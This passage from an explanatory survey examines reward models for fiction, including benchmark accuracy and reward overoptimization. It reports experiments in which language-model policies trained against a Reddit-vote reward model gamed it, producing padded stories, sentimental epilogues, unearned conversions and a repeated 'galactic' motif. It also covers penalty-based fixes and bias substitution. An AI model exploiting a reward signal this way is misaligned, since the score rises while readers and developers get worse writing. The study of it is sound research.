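The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a reward model could have done fairly well by counting words. The team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. That left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 later pairs for testing. The test stories average 550 words.

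These corrections mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs that were not controlled for posting time levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test set. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs controlled for posting time but not length, reached 70%, but usually just scored the longer story higher. The same small model did better than either when trained on the 43,827 cleaned pairs.

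Accuracy here is the share of test pairs in which the higher-voted story gets the higher score, so random guessing would score 50%. Fein and colleagues tried ten off-the-shelf language models as judges, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of pairs. Their own Bradley–Terry reward model, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reached 78%, as did a model they trained to answer "A" or "B".

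People wrote all the stories in the dataset, but a reward model used in training has to score stories written by a policy. To check whether the learned preferences carry over, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. For each prompt, 46 crowd workers compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories. They chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom story 41% of the time, while Claude's choices were no better than chance.

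Fein and colleagues count this as validation, and it does show that something carried over. But they compared the best of 64 stories with the worst, the easiest comparison the ranking allowed. Even then, readers only slightly preferred the stories that training would push a policy towards. In the Bradley–Terry formula, their 57 to 41 split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.33, a third of the gap between the forgiving letter and the shopping list in the earlier example.

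### What an upvote measures

The Bradley–Terry formula describes a reader who compares two stories and picks one. LitBench labels don't require that comparison, because the people who upvoted one story may never have opened the other. Upvote totals also leave out the people who read a story and moved on, so a story that many people saw but only a small share enjoyed can beat one that delighted a small audience.

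People also upvote for reasons besides the writing. Fein and colleagues cite research linking upvoting to altruism and the wish to express individuality, and they note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Most votes presumably come soon after reading, so they reflect how a story felt at the end, not what the reader thought of it a week later.

Converting the vote counts into a label discards more information. A win by 30 votes to 10 gets the same label as a win by 3,000 votes to 10. The votes themselves don't record whether a reader cried, laughed or admired the prose. *UniCreative* (2026) even describes LitBench's preferences as "expert-annotated", although they come from readers' votes.

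Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see what the winners had in common. Many winners had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, such as a story about a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Many losing stories were dry and unemotional, or confusing, such as a science-fiction story with too many characters. Grammatical errors rarely explained a loss. This was an informal reading of a small sample, but it suggests that these voters rewarded cleverness at least as much as attempts to make them cry. Clever twists can also be unearned, especially in stories this short.

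### When both texts are competent

A reward model can pick many winners just by detecting bad writing, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it recognises good writing. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two abilities with the WritingPreferenceBench dataset. It has 1,800 pairs of texts written by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. A filter first removed about 15% of the texts for errors or for ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality, including style and emotional resonance. A pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least a point. The dataset covers fiction, poetry and scripts, but also advertisements, product manuals and internet humour.

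Four standard reward models, which give a score and no explanation, averaged 52.7% on these pairs. Ying and colleagues contrast this with the 95% that reward models reach on the objective tasks in RewardBench, a general test of safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. They also tested three reasoning reward models, which write out a comparison before choosing. They report 81.8% for this type, but that figure comes from one model in one language.

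| Reward model | Writes reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The reasoning models score about 65%, averaged the same way as the 52.7%. The English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one model out barely changes the average.

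Near-chance accuracy matters because reinforcement learning acts on differences between a reward model's scores, even when those differences have almost nothing to do with quality. In 100 pairs, a model with 52.7% accuracy scores the annotators' choice higher about 53 times and the other text higher about 47 times, a difference of five or six pairs. At 78% accuracy, the difference is 56 pairs. A policy trained on the weaker model could raise its score substantially with little improvement that readers would notice, and its writing would shift towards whatever features the reward model scores highly.

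The low scores may not be entirely due to flaws in the models. In the Chakrabarty study, two general readers agreed on only about 54% of pairs, so even a model that matched one reader's taste perfectly would predict another's poorly. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench had eight hours of training and a shared rubric, which should have made them more consistent, but the reward models were not given that rubric. The pairs are also less evenly matched in length than Ying and colleagues suggest. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at about 962 and 792. A model that favours long texts would have had an advantage.

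Accuracy also varies widely between genres. AceMath was right on 61.5% of Chinese role-play pairs but only 18.2% of Chinese poetry pairs, while Skywork-Gemma got 81.8% on the same poetry. Ying and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle patterns specific to each genre. But chance would explain the poetry scores equally well. Almost all of them are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that there were only about eleven pairs, and random guessing on eleven pairs would give a score between 18% and 82% about 99 times in 100.

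The results for English scripts are harder to attribute to chance. Ying and colleagues also used 14 general language models as judges, and 13 of them scored below 50% on scripts. Three scored 17.4%, or about 4 of 23 pairs. Random guessing would score that low or lower about once in 770 attempts. Scores that far below chance mean the judges consistently favoured something the annotators marked down, although the study doesn't identify what it was.

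### Building a reward model for stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark and a reward model specifically for fiction. Each of the 1,133 items in the benchmark, StoryRMB, has a premise, one chosen story and three rejected ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o was the best existing model, at 66.3%, while several dedicated reward models did worse than guessing, including one at 14.9%. These figures can't be compared directly with accuracy on pairs. If a model favoured the chosen story over each of the others by the same Bradley–Terry gap, 66.3% on sets of four would correspond to about 86% on pairs.

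In 509 of the benchmark's items, a person wrote the chosen story and language models wrote the other three. Annotators, who were students of English, confirmed that the human story was the best. In the other 624, language models wrote all four stories and four more language models ranked them. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models disagreed strongly, which happened in 230 items. In the remaining 394, about a third of the benchmark, the "human preference" started as the models' ranking. People checked that ranking, and it stood if they couldn't decide.

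This complicates a main finding, that existing reward models favour stories by language models over stories by people. The reward models did much worse on items where a person wrote the chosen story. Xia and colleagues also tested a common method of scoring stories with a language model. This method picked the chosen story in 94% of the all-machine items and 54% of the items with a human story. A bias towards machine prose would produce that gap, but language models also drafted many of the right answers in the all-machine items, so another language model could be expected to agree with them.

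Xia and colleagues sorted the items by the quality that most clearly set the chosen story apart, and found that existing models generally did best when that quality was fluency. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 73.3% of the fluency items and 63.7% of the creativity items. They conclude that reward models tend to favour fluent stories. The scores show that the models detect fluency more reliably than creativity, but a model could do that without overvaluing fluency. Even so, a policy can learn only from what its reward model detects, so fluent prose would be among the first things it learned.

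Their own reward model, StoryReward, learned from roughly 100,000 pairs, and readers decided very few of them:

- About 6,000 pairs came from Douban, a Chinese website, where the story with more readers counted as preferred.
- In about 30,000, a language model rewrote part of a human story, and the original counted as preferred.
- In about 10,000, two language models wrote from similar instructions but only one could see a human version of the story, and its text counted as preferred.
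- In most of the rest, a language model picked the winner or the larger of two models won by default.

The better of the two versions of StoryReward scored 75.0% on StoryRMB. When Xia and colleagues replaced the Douban pairs, which reflect readers' behaviour, with machine-made ones, accuracy fell by only about one point, to 73.9%. Replacing the rewritten stories had the largest effect, lowering accuracy to 69.9%.

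In some of those rewrites, the language model had to keep the events but change the emotional tone, or change only the final scene. In others, it had to make the prose more poetic or add more inner conflict. The rewrite always counted as the worse version, even if the original was more sentimental. Xia and colleagues checked only 20 samples to test the assumption that human stories are better. A reward model trained this way might learn to mark down lyricism and anguish only because a machine had added them, which could make it less prone to reward sentimentality.

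In an early attempt, Xia and colleagues trained a reward model with human stories as the preferred texts and machine stories as the rejected ones, and it scored below 30%. They suspect that it learned superficial differences between human and machine prose instead of what makes a story good. The final model may have a milder version of the same problem. The stories it picked varied more in sentence length than the benchmark's chosen stories did, by about 12% on a statistical measure. Human writing tends to vary in this way, so the model may be using this variation as a proxy for quality, which a policy could exploit by adding a few three-word sentences.

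### Does it help a judge to write out its reasons?

LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench appear to disagree about whether reasoning helps models judge creative writing. In LitBench, Fein and colleagues trained models on the same pairs with and without written explanations, and the explanations lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. In WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues concluded from the 81.8% result that judging creative work probably requires reasoning.

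The LitBench comparison is better controlled, but its explanations came from GPT-4.1, which was right on only 70% of the test pairs. The trained model may have learned the habits of a weaker judge. The experiment shows that training on another model's explanations can hurt performance, but not whether better explanations would help.

WritingPreferenceBench can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reward models it tests also differ in their starting models and training data. Two of the reasoning reward models have 7 billion parameters and come from the same family, yet one scored 81.8% in English and the other 56.8%, so something besides reasoning must explain the gap. Among the general language models used as judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was 0.08. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which isn't one, scored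 68.7%.

A cleaner test switches reasoning on and off in the same model. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-32B on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Accuracy was 61.6% without reasoning and 63.9% with it, a difference of about six pairs, which could easily be chance. Giving the model written criteria didn't help either. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), reasoning also did not meaningfully improve agreement with human ratings of pictures.

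*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why training a judge to reason can fail. With only two possible answers, a judge will often be right despite a bad explanation, and training then reinforces the explanation along with the answer. Their method uses critiques written by people to teach a second model which points a good critique should cover, then rewards the judge for covering them. This judge scored 69.6% on LitBench, compared with 67.2% without the critique reward. Both figures are well below the 78% of LitBench's own models, although Li and colleagues trained on a broader mix of data. A larger model from the family behind the 81.8% result scored only 65.1% on the same test.

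The two findings don't really conflict. Written reasoning by itself has shown no reliable benefit in judging fiction, and the 81.8% probably reflects something else about that one model. Learning from the reasons people give for their choices may help a little, and would restore some of the information a bare choice leaves out. However, the human critiques in Li and colleagues' study came from a general dataset, not from readers explaining why a story moved them.

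### Testing for a taste for sentiment

Automated judges can respond strongly to differences that readers hardly care about. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models with stories by similar non-reasoning models, using 60 blinded pairs and seven human annotators. The annotators chose GPT-5's stories over GPT-4o's 60% to 63% of the time, but chose DeepSeek-R1's over DeepSeek-V3's only 43% of the time. An ensemble of language models favoured the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs.

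Reward models could have equally strong tastes for sentimental endings, suspense or moral uplift. Neither LitBench, WritingPreferenceBench nor StoryAlign includes a test for them. The nearest thing to one comes from Baldo and colleagues, who used LitBench's reward model to train a policy. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 of the policy's stories along with their scores and looked for flaws that the higher-scoring ones shared. By the end it had found 15 kinds of flaw, and several resemble manipulative craft:

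- After the story has ended, paragraphs of sentimental reflection repeat its themes.
- An opponent gives in to the hero after a short speech, often in tears.
- A twist reveals that the hero's guilty act secretly saved many lives.
- Each revelation immediately raises another question, long after the reader has understood the idea.

The list suggests that the reward model favors sentiment, uplift and suspense, but it doesn't measure their effect on scores. The second model was told to find flaws that the reward model was rewarding, and it needed examples from only two prompts to add a flaw to the list. Nobody removed a sentimental ending and scored the story again. Such endings also make stories longer, and excessive length appears on the same list more than once. LitBench's training pairs were balanced for length, but many of the policy's stories ran past 2,000 words, several times the length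 of a typical story in the dataset. The reward model may therefore have been rewarding length rather than sentiment.

A direct test would give each of a few hundred stories two endings of equal length, one sentimental and one restrained. People should write both endings, since a reward model may favour machine prose. The average score gap would measure how much the reward model favours sentiment. A gap of 0.5 would predict that about 62 in 100 readers choose the sentimental version. If readers did choose it at that rate, the scores would match their taste, whereas an even split would mean that the preference came from the reward model alone. LitBench's reward models are public, so most of the work would be writing the endings.

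That test would detect a preference for sentiment, but not whether the preference depends on the sentiment being earned. To test that, the stories would also have to vary in what comes before the ending. Suppose the mother's forgiving letter adds 0.8 to the score of a story that has prepared for it. If it also adds 0.8 to a story that hasn't, the reward model is rewarding the letter itself. If it adds only 0.1 there, most of the increase in the first story depends on the preparation.

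Such a test would not work for a cliffhanger if the reward model scores one chapter at a time, because the model, like a human rater, would not have the next chapter.

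## What happens when a model is trained against a story reward model

If a reward model slightly overvalues stories in which a dead mother has left a forgiving letter, that bias does no harm while the model is only used for scoring. Once a developer trains a policy on those scores, every update favours the highest-scoring stories, so even a slight bias can change what the policy writes.

### How selection enlarges a small preference

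Suppose a story's score has three parts:

r = q + b·m + e

Here q is the story's quality, m is how heavily it uses some manipulative feature, such as an unearned deathbed scene, and e is everything else that affects the score by accident. The three are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The number b is how much the reward model favours the feature. If b is 0.3 and two stories differ only by one standard deviation in m, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the more manipulative one a 57% chance of winning.

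Now suppose a developer draws n stories and keeps the one with the highest score. The variance of the score is 1 + b² + 1, so its standard deviation, σ_r, is √2.09, or about 1.45. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution has an average value, E_n, which is 1.77 when n is 16. The winning story therefore scores σ_r·E_n above the mean on average. For each point that a story scores above the mean, its m is above average by b/σ_r², because b is the covariance between m and the score. Multiplying the two gives

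average rise in m = (b/σ_r)·E_n = (0.3/1.45) × 1.77 ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for q, with 1 in place of b, gives 1.22. The share of stories with an m above 1.28 is 10% before selection and about 18% among the winners.

Drawing more stories adds little, because E_n can't exceed √(2 log n), a standard bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse this kind of selection. Even picking the best of 1,000 stories raises m by only 0.67 standard deviations. Repeating the selection adds much more. If the policy learns to write like the winners, and each new round starts from there with the same spread, five rounds raise m by 1.8 standard deviations, which makes the average story more manipulative than about 97 in 100 of the originals.

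Quality rises even faster in this example, so readers might accept the increase in m. But quality can't keep rising at that rate. Once the sixteen stories for a prompt are about equally good, q stops varying and selection acts on the remaining differences. The standard deviation of the score drops to 1.04, and each round then raises m by 0.51 instead of 0.37. A weak preference therefore has the most influence when all the stories are competent, which is also when the reward models in WritingPreferenceBench were least accurate.

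The accidental part, e, rises by 1.22, as much as quality does. The formula draws a new e for each story, so a policy could learn nothing from it. But a real reward model repeats the same mistakes, and a policy can learn them.

All of this is an illustration. Nobody has measured b for a manipulative feature in fiction, and the features of real stories are not independent or exactly normally distributed.

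### Why quality can fall while the score rises

Quality never falls in the illustration. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this holds whenever the errors in a score are normal and independent of quality. Selecting on the score then raises quality, though by less than it raises the score. In their experiments, however, true quality rose and then fell. They called this overoptimization, and most later research on it starts from their work.

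Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its choices trained smaller reward models, and they then selected text using the smaller models' scores. When they kept the best of n answers, the large model's score followed the curve

true score = d(a − c·d)

where a and c are fitted constants and d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The score peaks at d = a/(2c) and then declines. They fitted the curve on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Adding a penalty for drift had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't make the policy any better at a given distance from its starting point.

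Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Longer answers may be better within that data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data. The same could happen with emotional writing. A closing paragraph of reflection might improve a Reddit story that ends abruptly, and the votes would teach a reward model to favour such paragraphs. But few people write stories with six of them, so the votes would provide little information about those stories.

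More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the divergence allowed to the policy. Once K passes log M, further drift brings no more real improvement and risks making the text worse. By that rule, a dataset ten times the size of LitBench's 43,827 pairs would raise the ceiling by only about 10%. Aouad and colleagues also compare reward optimization to picking from a series of normal random variables using noisy comparisons, which gives the simple model above some support.

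Both studies treat a large reward model's preferences as the truth. If that model scored unearned endings higher, a policy that wrote more of them would count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that raters may choose answers that only appear to give them what they want, and they say their experiments don't address this problem. Manipulation that readers approve of is an example of it.

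### Two hundred steps on Reddit's taste

Baldo and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on fiction. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model, for 200 steps against LitBench's reward model, which was trained on Reddit votes. They evaluated it with a separate benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing. At each check, the model wrote 96 stories, and another language model, GLM 5.2, scored them on 22 criteria, nine of which are faults that count against a story. The average becomes a score out of 100.

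The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8 by the end. Some of that drop could be chance, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements.

The change in the stories is harder to attribute to luck. Baldo and colleagues gave the policy 971 prompts that it hadn't trained on. By the end of training, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Science fiction is popular on r/WritingPrompts, so a galactic empire may often have helped a story win votes there. One such story among several different replies to a prompt is no problem, but the reward model scores each story separately, so it couldn't penalize the policy for using the same idea hundreds of times.

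The policy's written reasoning also changed. The share of reasoning passages that mentioned r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning. Recalling the forum may have helped the policy write the kind of story that forum users upvote. Thinking about an audience isn't manipulative in itself, but the increase suggests that training fitted the policy closely to one group of readers.

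Similar habits can reach finished products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes models that kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI removed a reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered words for creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then, and it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### The fifteen behaviours

Neither goblins nor galaxies manipulate anyone. For signs of manipulative craft, the better evidence is the list of flaws in high-scoring stories, four of which appeared in the previous section. It comes from a second training run, in which Baldo and colleagues tested a method they call Dynalize. Each new flaw that GLM 5.2 reported became a penalty if it passed a check for duplicates. Fifteen did so:

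| Training step | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but is circular or contradictory |
| 15 | Garbled text, such as stray Chinese characters in mid-sentence |
| 25 and 45 | Excessive length, with extra scenes and epilogues |
| 30 | Repeated confrontations that make the same point |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to a cosmic scale |
| 50 | Sentimental epilogues |
| 55 | Characters who deliver philosophical lectures |
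| 85 | Worlds that serve as allegories of one emotional lesson |
| 90 | A line from the prompt that returns as a refrain |
| 95 | Opponents who give in after a short speech |
| 100 | Heroes whose idea becomes a worldwide movement |
| 110 | Characters whose names change partway through |
| 135 | Twists that turn a guilty act into a heroic one |
| 175 | Mock documents, such as system logs, in the middle of the prose |
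| 180 | Revelations that continue after the reader has understood |

Four of these are mainly about emotion, and the full descriptions show why they could count as unearned. The conversions, often in tears or awe, happen within a single scene without a believable motive, so the reader enjoys a reconciliation that the story hasn't prepared. The twists use the hero's guilt to involve the reader, then remove it without requiring anything of the hero, which fits Wilde's complaint about wanting an emotion without paying for it.

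The allegorical worlds are odder. GLM 5.2's examples include societies organized around toothpaste or bridge engineering, with characters who exist only to explain what the arrangement teaches about pain or connection. This is heavy-handed, but it is a weak case of manipulation because readers can see exactly how the story is meant to affect them. The sentimental epilogues, which often close on a poetic line, resemble Kundera's second tear because they dwell on how moving the story was after it has already moved the reader.

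The other behaviours are mostly ordinary bad writing. In one story with cosmic stakes, a sheep turned out to be a "world anchor" that kept a continent from destruction. Five of the fifteen descriptions refer to excessive length or padding.

GLM 5.2's instructions for finding flaws gave examples, including inflated length and formulaic openings and closings. It is therefore unsurprising that GLM 5.2 flagged length, and the examples may have made it more likely to flag endings. But the instructions didn't mention sentiment, tears or vindication, and they told it to return an empty list rather than penalize real quality. GLM 5.2 therefore seems more likely to have found the emotional behaviours in the stories than to have taken them from the instructions.

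Garbled text is an example of a flaw that can appear in high-scoring stories without having raised their scores. Readers don't vote for stray characters in the middle of a sentence, so a reward model is unlikely to have learned to reward them from LitBench's votes. The model probably saw too little garbled text in training to learn to penalize it, so stories that scored well for other reasons kept their scores. The same could be true of a tearful conversion, if the reward model rewarded the speech and ignored what followed.

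The order of the fifteen flaws isn't a ranking either, because each appeared in a policy that was already being penalized for the earlier ones. The first length penalty began at step 25, a revised version at step 45, and the penalty for sentimental epilogues at step 50. By then, the policy might have been adding sentiment because the earlier penalties had made other ways of increasing reward less effective.

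To check that the behaviours weren't confined to that run, Baldo and colleagues had a judge look for them in stories that both policies wrote for new prompts. The judge found them more often in stories by the policy trained without penalties. Across fiction and a clinical counselling task, the researchers report that the patterns their reward models favoured spread to most of the unpenalized policies' responses.

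They tested only one story reward model, and another might reward different habits. Long-windedness is the most likely to recur. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that five good general-purpose reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The writing policy in *Writing-Zero* (2025) also grew wordier, partly by adding praise of its own work at the end. Nobody has tested whether other reward models favour tearful villains or hidden heroism, and those preferences may reflect the taste of one forum.

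### Subtracting a penalty for each flaw

Dynalize puts the list to use during training. A judge checks every new story against the current penalties, and the policy learns from

r − λ·Σh

where r is the reward model's score, and each h is 1 if the judge finds that flaw in the story and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol Σ means that the flaws are added up, and λ is the cost of each one, which Baldo and colleagues set at 0.5.

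The four stories in the first section scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, which gave the forgiving letter the highest score and an advantage of +1.0. If the judge penalizes the letter for running far too long, ending with a sentimental epilogue and including an instant conversion, its score might fall to 0.5. The group's average would then fall to 0.625, so the letter's advantage would become −0.125 and the shopping list's would rise from 0 to +0.375. Training would then make the letter slightly less likely and the shopping list more likely.

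The penalty is the same size no matter how much the flaw raises the reward model's score. A penalty of 0.5 more than cancels the gain from a sentimental epilogue that adds 0.3 to a story's score, but if the epilogue adds 1.5, the policy still gains 1.0 by writing one.

Penalizing a flaw works only while the policy still sometimes writes a story without it. If all sixteen stories for a prompt have the flaw, each loses 0.5, the average also falls by 0.5, and the advantages don't change. If one story avoids it, that story's advantage rises by about 0.47. This is a good reason to look for new flaws every few steps.

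Some of the descriptions contain information that a reader's choice doesn't. The penalty for conversions applies only when the opponent changes sides without sustained conflict or a believable motive, and the penalty for epilogues applies only after the story has reached its natural resolution. A judge that applied them well would not penalize a hard-won reconciliation, so it would come close to distinguishing earned feeling from unearned feeling. The descriptions don't show how often the judge gets this right in fiction, and a careless judge would discourage emotion whether or not the story had earned it.

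The method misses patterns that show up only across many stories, because each penalty has to describe a fault that a judge can recognize in a single story. The word "galactic" is not a fault in one story, and no penalty on the list mentions it. Subtle manipulation would probably also go unpenalized, because GLM 5.2, like a human rater, can mark down only what it detects.

With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, compared with 58.9 and 54.8 without them. But the reward model scored the unpenalized policy higher, at 12.19 against 10.93. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that about 78 readers in 100 would choose the unpenalized policy's story.

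GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored the benchmark, so part of the improvement may come from training the policy towards GLM 5.2's own preferences. In counselling, two other language models rated the same conversations and agreed that the penalties helped, but Baldo and colleagues didn't repeat this check for stories. The fall from 58.9 to 54.8 doesn't have this problem, because that run used no penalties and GLM 5.2 had no part in training the policy. Its scores may still reflect unusual preferences in fiction.

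Readers might agree with the reward model. People who upvote stories on Reddit may enjoy the tearful villains and long goodbyes, in which case the reward model's scores would match their taste and the benchmark's standard would be stricter than theirs. Readers could settle this by comparing stories from the middle of the unpenalized run with stories from its end. If they preferred the earlier stories, the later behaviours would reflect errors in the reward model. A preference for the later stories would raise the question of whether it would last after someone pointed out how the endings worked.

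### Whether the pressure moves elsewhere

Penalizing one flaw can encourage another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a general-purpose reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

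Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to features that tend to occur together. Length and confidence both raise the score, so when length is penalized, the policy relies more on confidence. They also proved that no test on a fixed set of texts can tell whether a bias has been removed or has shifted to another feature. A developer has to examine what the newly trained policy writes and measure features other than the one being corrected. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it had worked.

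Dynalize meets part of that standard, since it repeatedly checks the policy's own stories for new flaws. Its benchmark score still fell 1.6 points from its peak, which could be due to chance or a flaw that nobody had identified. A model penalized for sentimental epilogues, for example, might move the sentiment into the final scene, where the penalty doesn't apply. The benchmark would detect that only if its judge gave the resulting stories lower scores.

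The other obvious remedy is to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this only in counselling, where a policy replies to a patient and a benchmark called MindEval rates its conversations with simulated patients. They built about 15,000 new pairs from replies the policy had written during training. In each pair, the preferred reply had a high score and no penalties, and the rejected one had at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

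Training on the new pairs barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test pairs, which went from 78.48% to 78.61%. The MindEval score of a fresh policy trained against it again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the flaws were new. The first policy had padded its replies with explanations of how each technique worked, whereas the second sometimes ended a conversation with a single word, such as "Night." The reward model seems to have overcorrected, as if it had learned from the new pairs that shorter replies were better. Other flaws came back, including asking several questions in one reply. Training on whole conversations, where the policy's repetition was visible to the reward model, didn't prevent the decline either.

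This is good evidence against making one round of repairs and then training for as long as before. It is weaker evidence against retraining in general, because the new pairs contained no new human judgements. The old reward model and the list of penalties determined which reply was better, so any flaw that neither penalized could end up in the preferred replies.

Gao and colleagues recommend regularly collecting fresh human feedback on the policy's latest output. For reinforcement learning, which follows a slightly different curve from best-of-n selection, they calculated that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final true score by an amount proportional to d·log k, if the curve's constants stayed the same from round to round. Story raters who kept seeing galactic empires would soon get tired of them, and their votes would correct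 the reward model. But if readers kept choosing stories with unearned endings, fresh votes would give the next reward model more evidence in favour of those endings.

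## Emotion, suspense and endings in tuned models' fiction

When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on Reddit votes, it wrote tearful conversions and sentimental epilogues. But most AI fiction comes from general assistants, which developers tune on requests of every kind. In the closest measurement so far, this broader tuning mostly made stories less emotional, though it should do the reverse if emotional effects win approval.

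### Four versions of one model

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model whose developer publishes its intermediate stages. The base version was trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained it to imitate example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning finally rewarded answers that a program could verify. Only the DPO stage is preference tuning, so the change between the SFT and DPO versions matters most.

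Li and colleagues had the models continue existing stories instead of inventing their own. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that writers had developed in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences, and each version of the model wrote five continuations from every cut. They compared these continuations with the rest of the original story, so the human and the model started with the same characters, situation and tone.

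Li and colleagues measured emotion with a classifier that gives each sentence one of 28 labels, including "neutral". It was originally trained on Reddit comments, so they trained it further on literary sentences labelled by GPT-5.5. They then grouped the labels. The "conflict" group covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, so a calm sentence about two people with incompatible plans may not count as conflict. The "surprise and curiosity" group also includes confusion and realization.

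### Less anger and surprise, but not less sadness

The table shows the percentage of sentences in each group for continuations of the *New Yorker* stories. It leaves out a small group of remaining emotions.

| Emotion | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
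| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth and affection | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The base model's continuations contained far more conflict than the human authors' text. SFT cut conflict to about half the human level. DPO had its largest effect on surprise and curiosity, which it cut almost in half. The last training stage changed little.

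The effect of SFT is hard to isolate because the base version received only the opening of the story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. As a check, Li and colleagues gave the base version the instruction too. Its combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, still far above the SFT version's 36.5% in the same check. The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem because both versions received the same instruction.

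When the models continued stories from the 40% mark, the combined share fell below the human level only after preference tuning with DPO. It was 42.5% after SFT, almost the same as the human authors' 42.0%, and 22.6% after DPO. When the models wrote only the last tenth of a story, SFT had already lowered the share to 29.2%, against 39.5% in the human endings, and DPO lowered it further to 20.6%.

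Sadness and warmth together rose slightly, from 15.0% of sentences in the human text to 16.5% in the final model's. Because neutral sentences had become so common, sadness and warmth rose more as a share of the sentences with any emotion, from 21% in the human text and after SFT to 29% after DPO. Tuning reduced anger and surprise, but fear's share of the emotional sentences also grew, so the increase wasn't limited to tender feelings.

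Li and colleagues didn't examine the training data, so they can't say what caused the change. The people or models that chose between the DPO pairs may have preferred calmer stories. Or the pairs may have consisted mostly of practical questions, which suit a neutral tone, and the model may have carried that tone over into fiction. A developer could test this by repeating DPO from the SFT version with all the fiction removed from the pairs. If surprise still fell by half, something other than judgements about stories would be the cause.

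### Other models and other kinds of story

Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three other models. The table gives the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity before and after tuning, with the figure for the matching human text in brackets.

| Model | *New Yorker* | Workshop | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 79.2 → 20.7 (41.0) | 44.9 → 19.5 (26.5) | 33.4 → 17.3 (23.2) |
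| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
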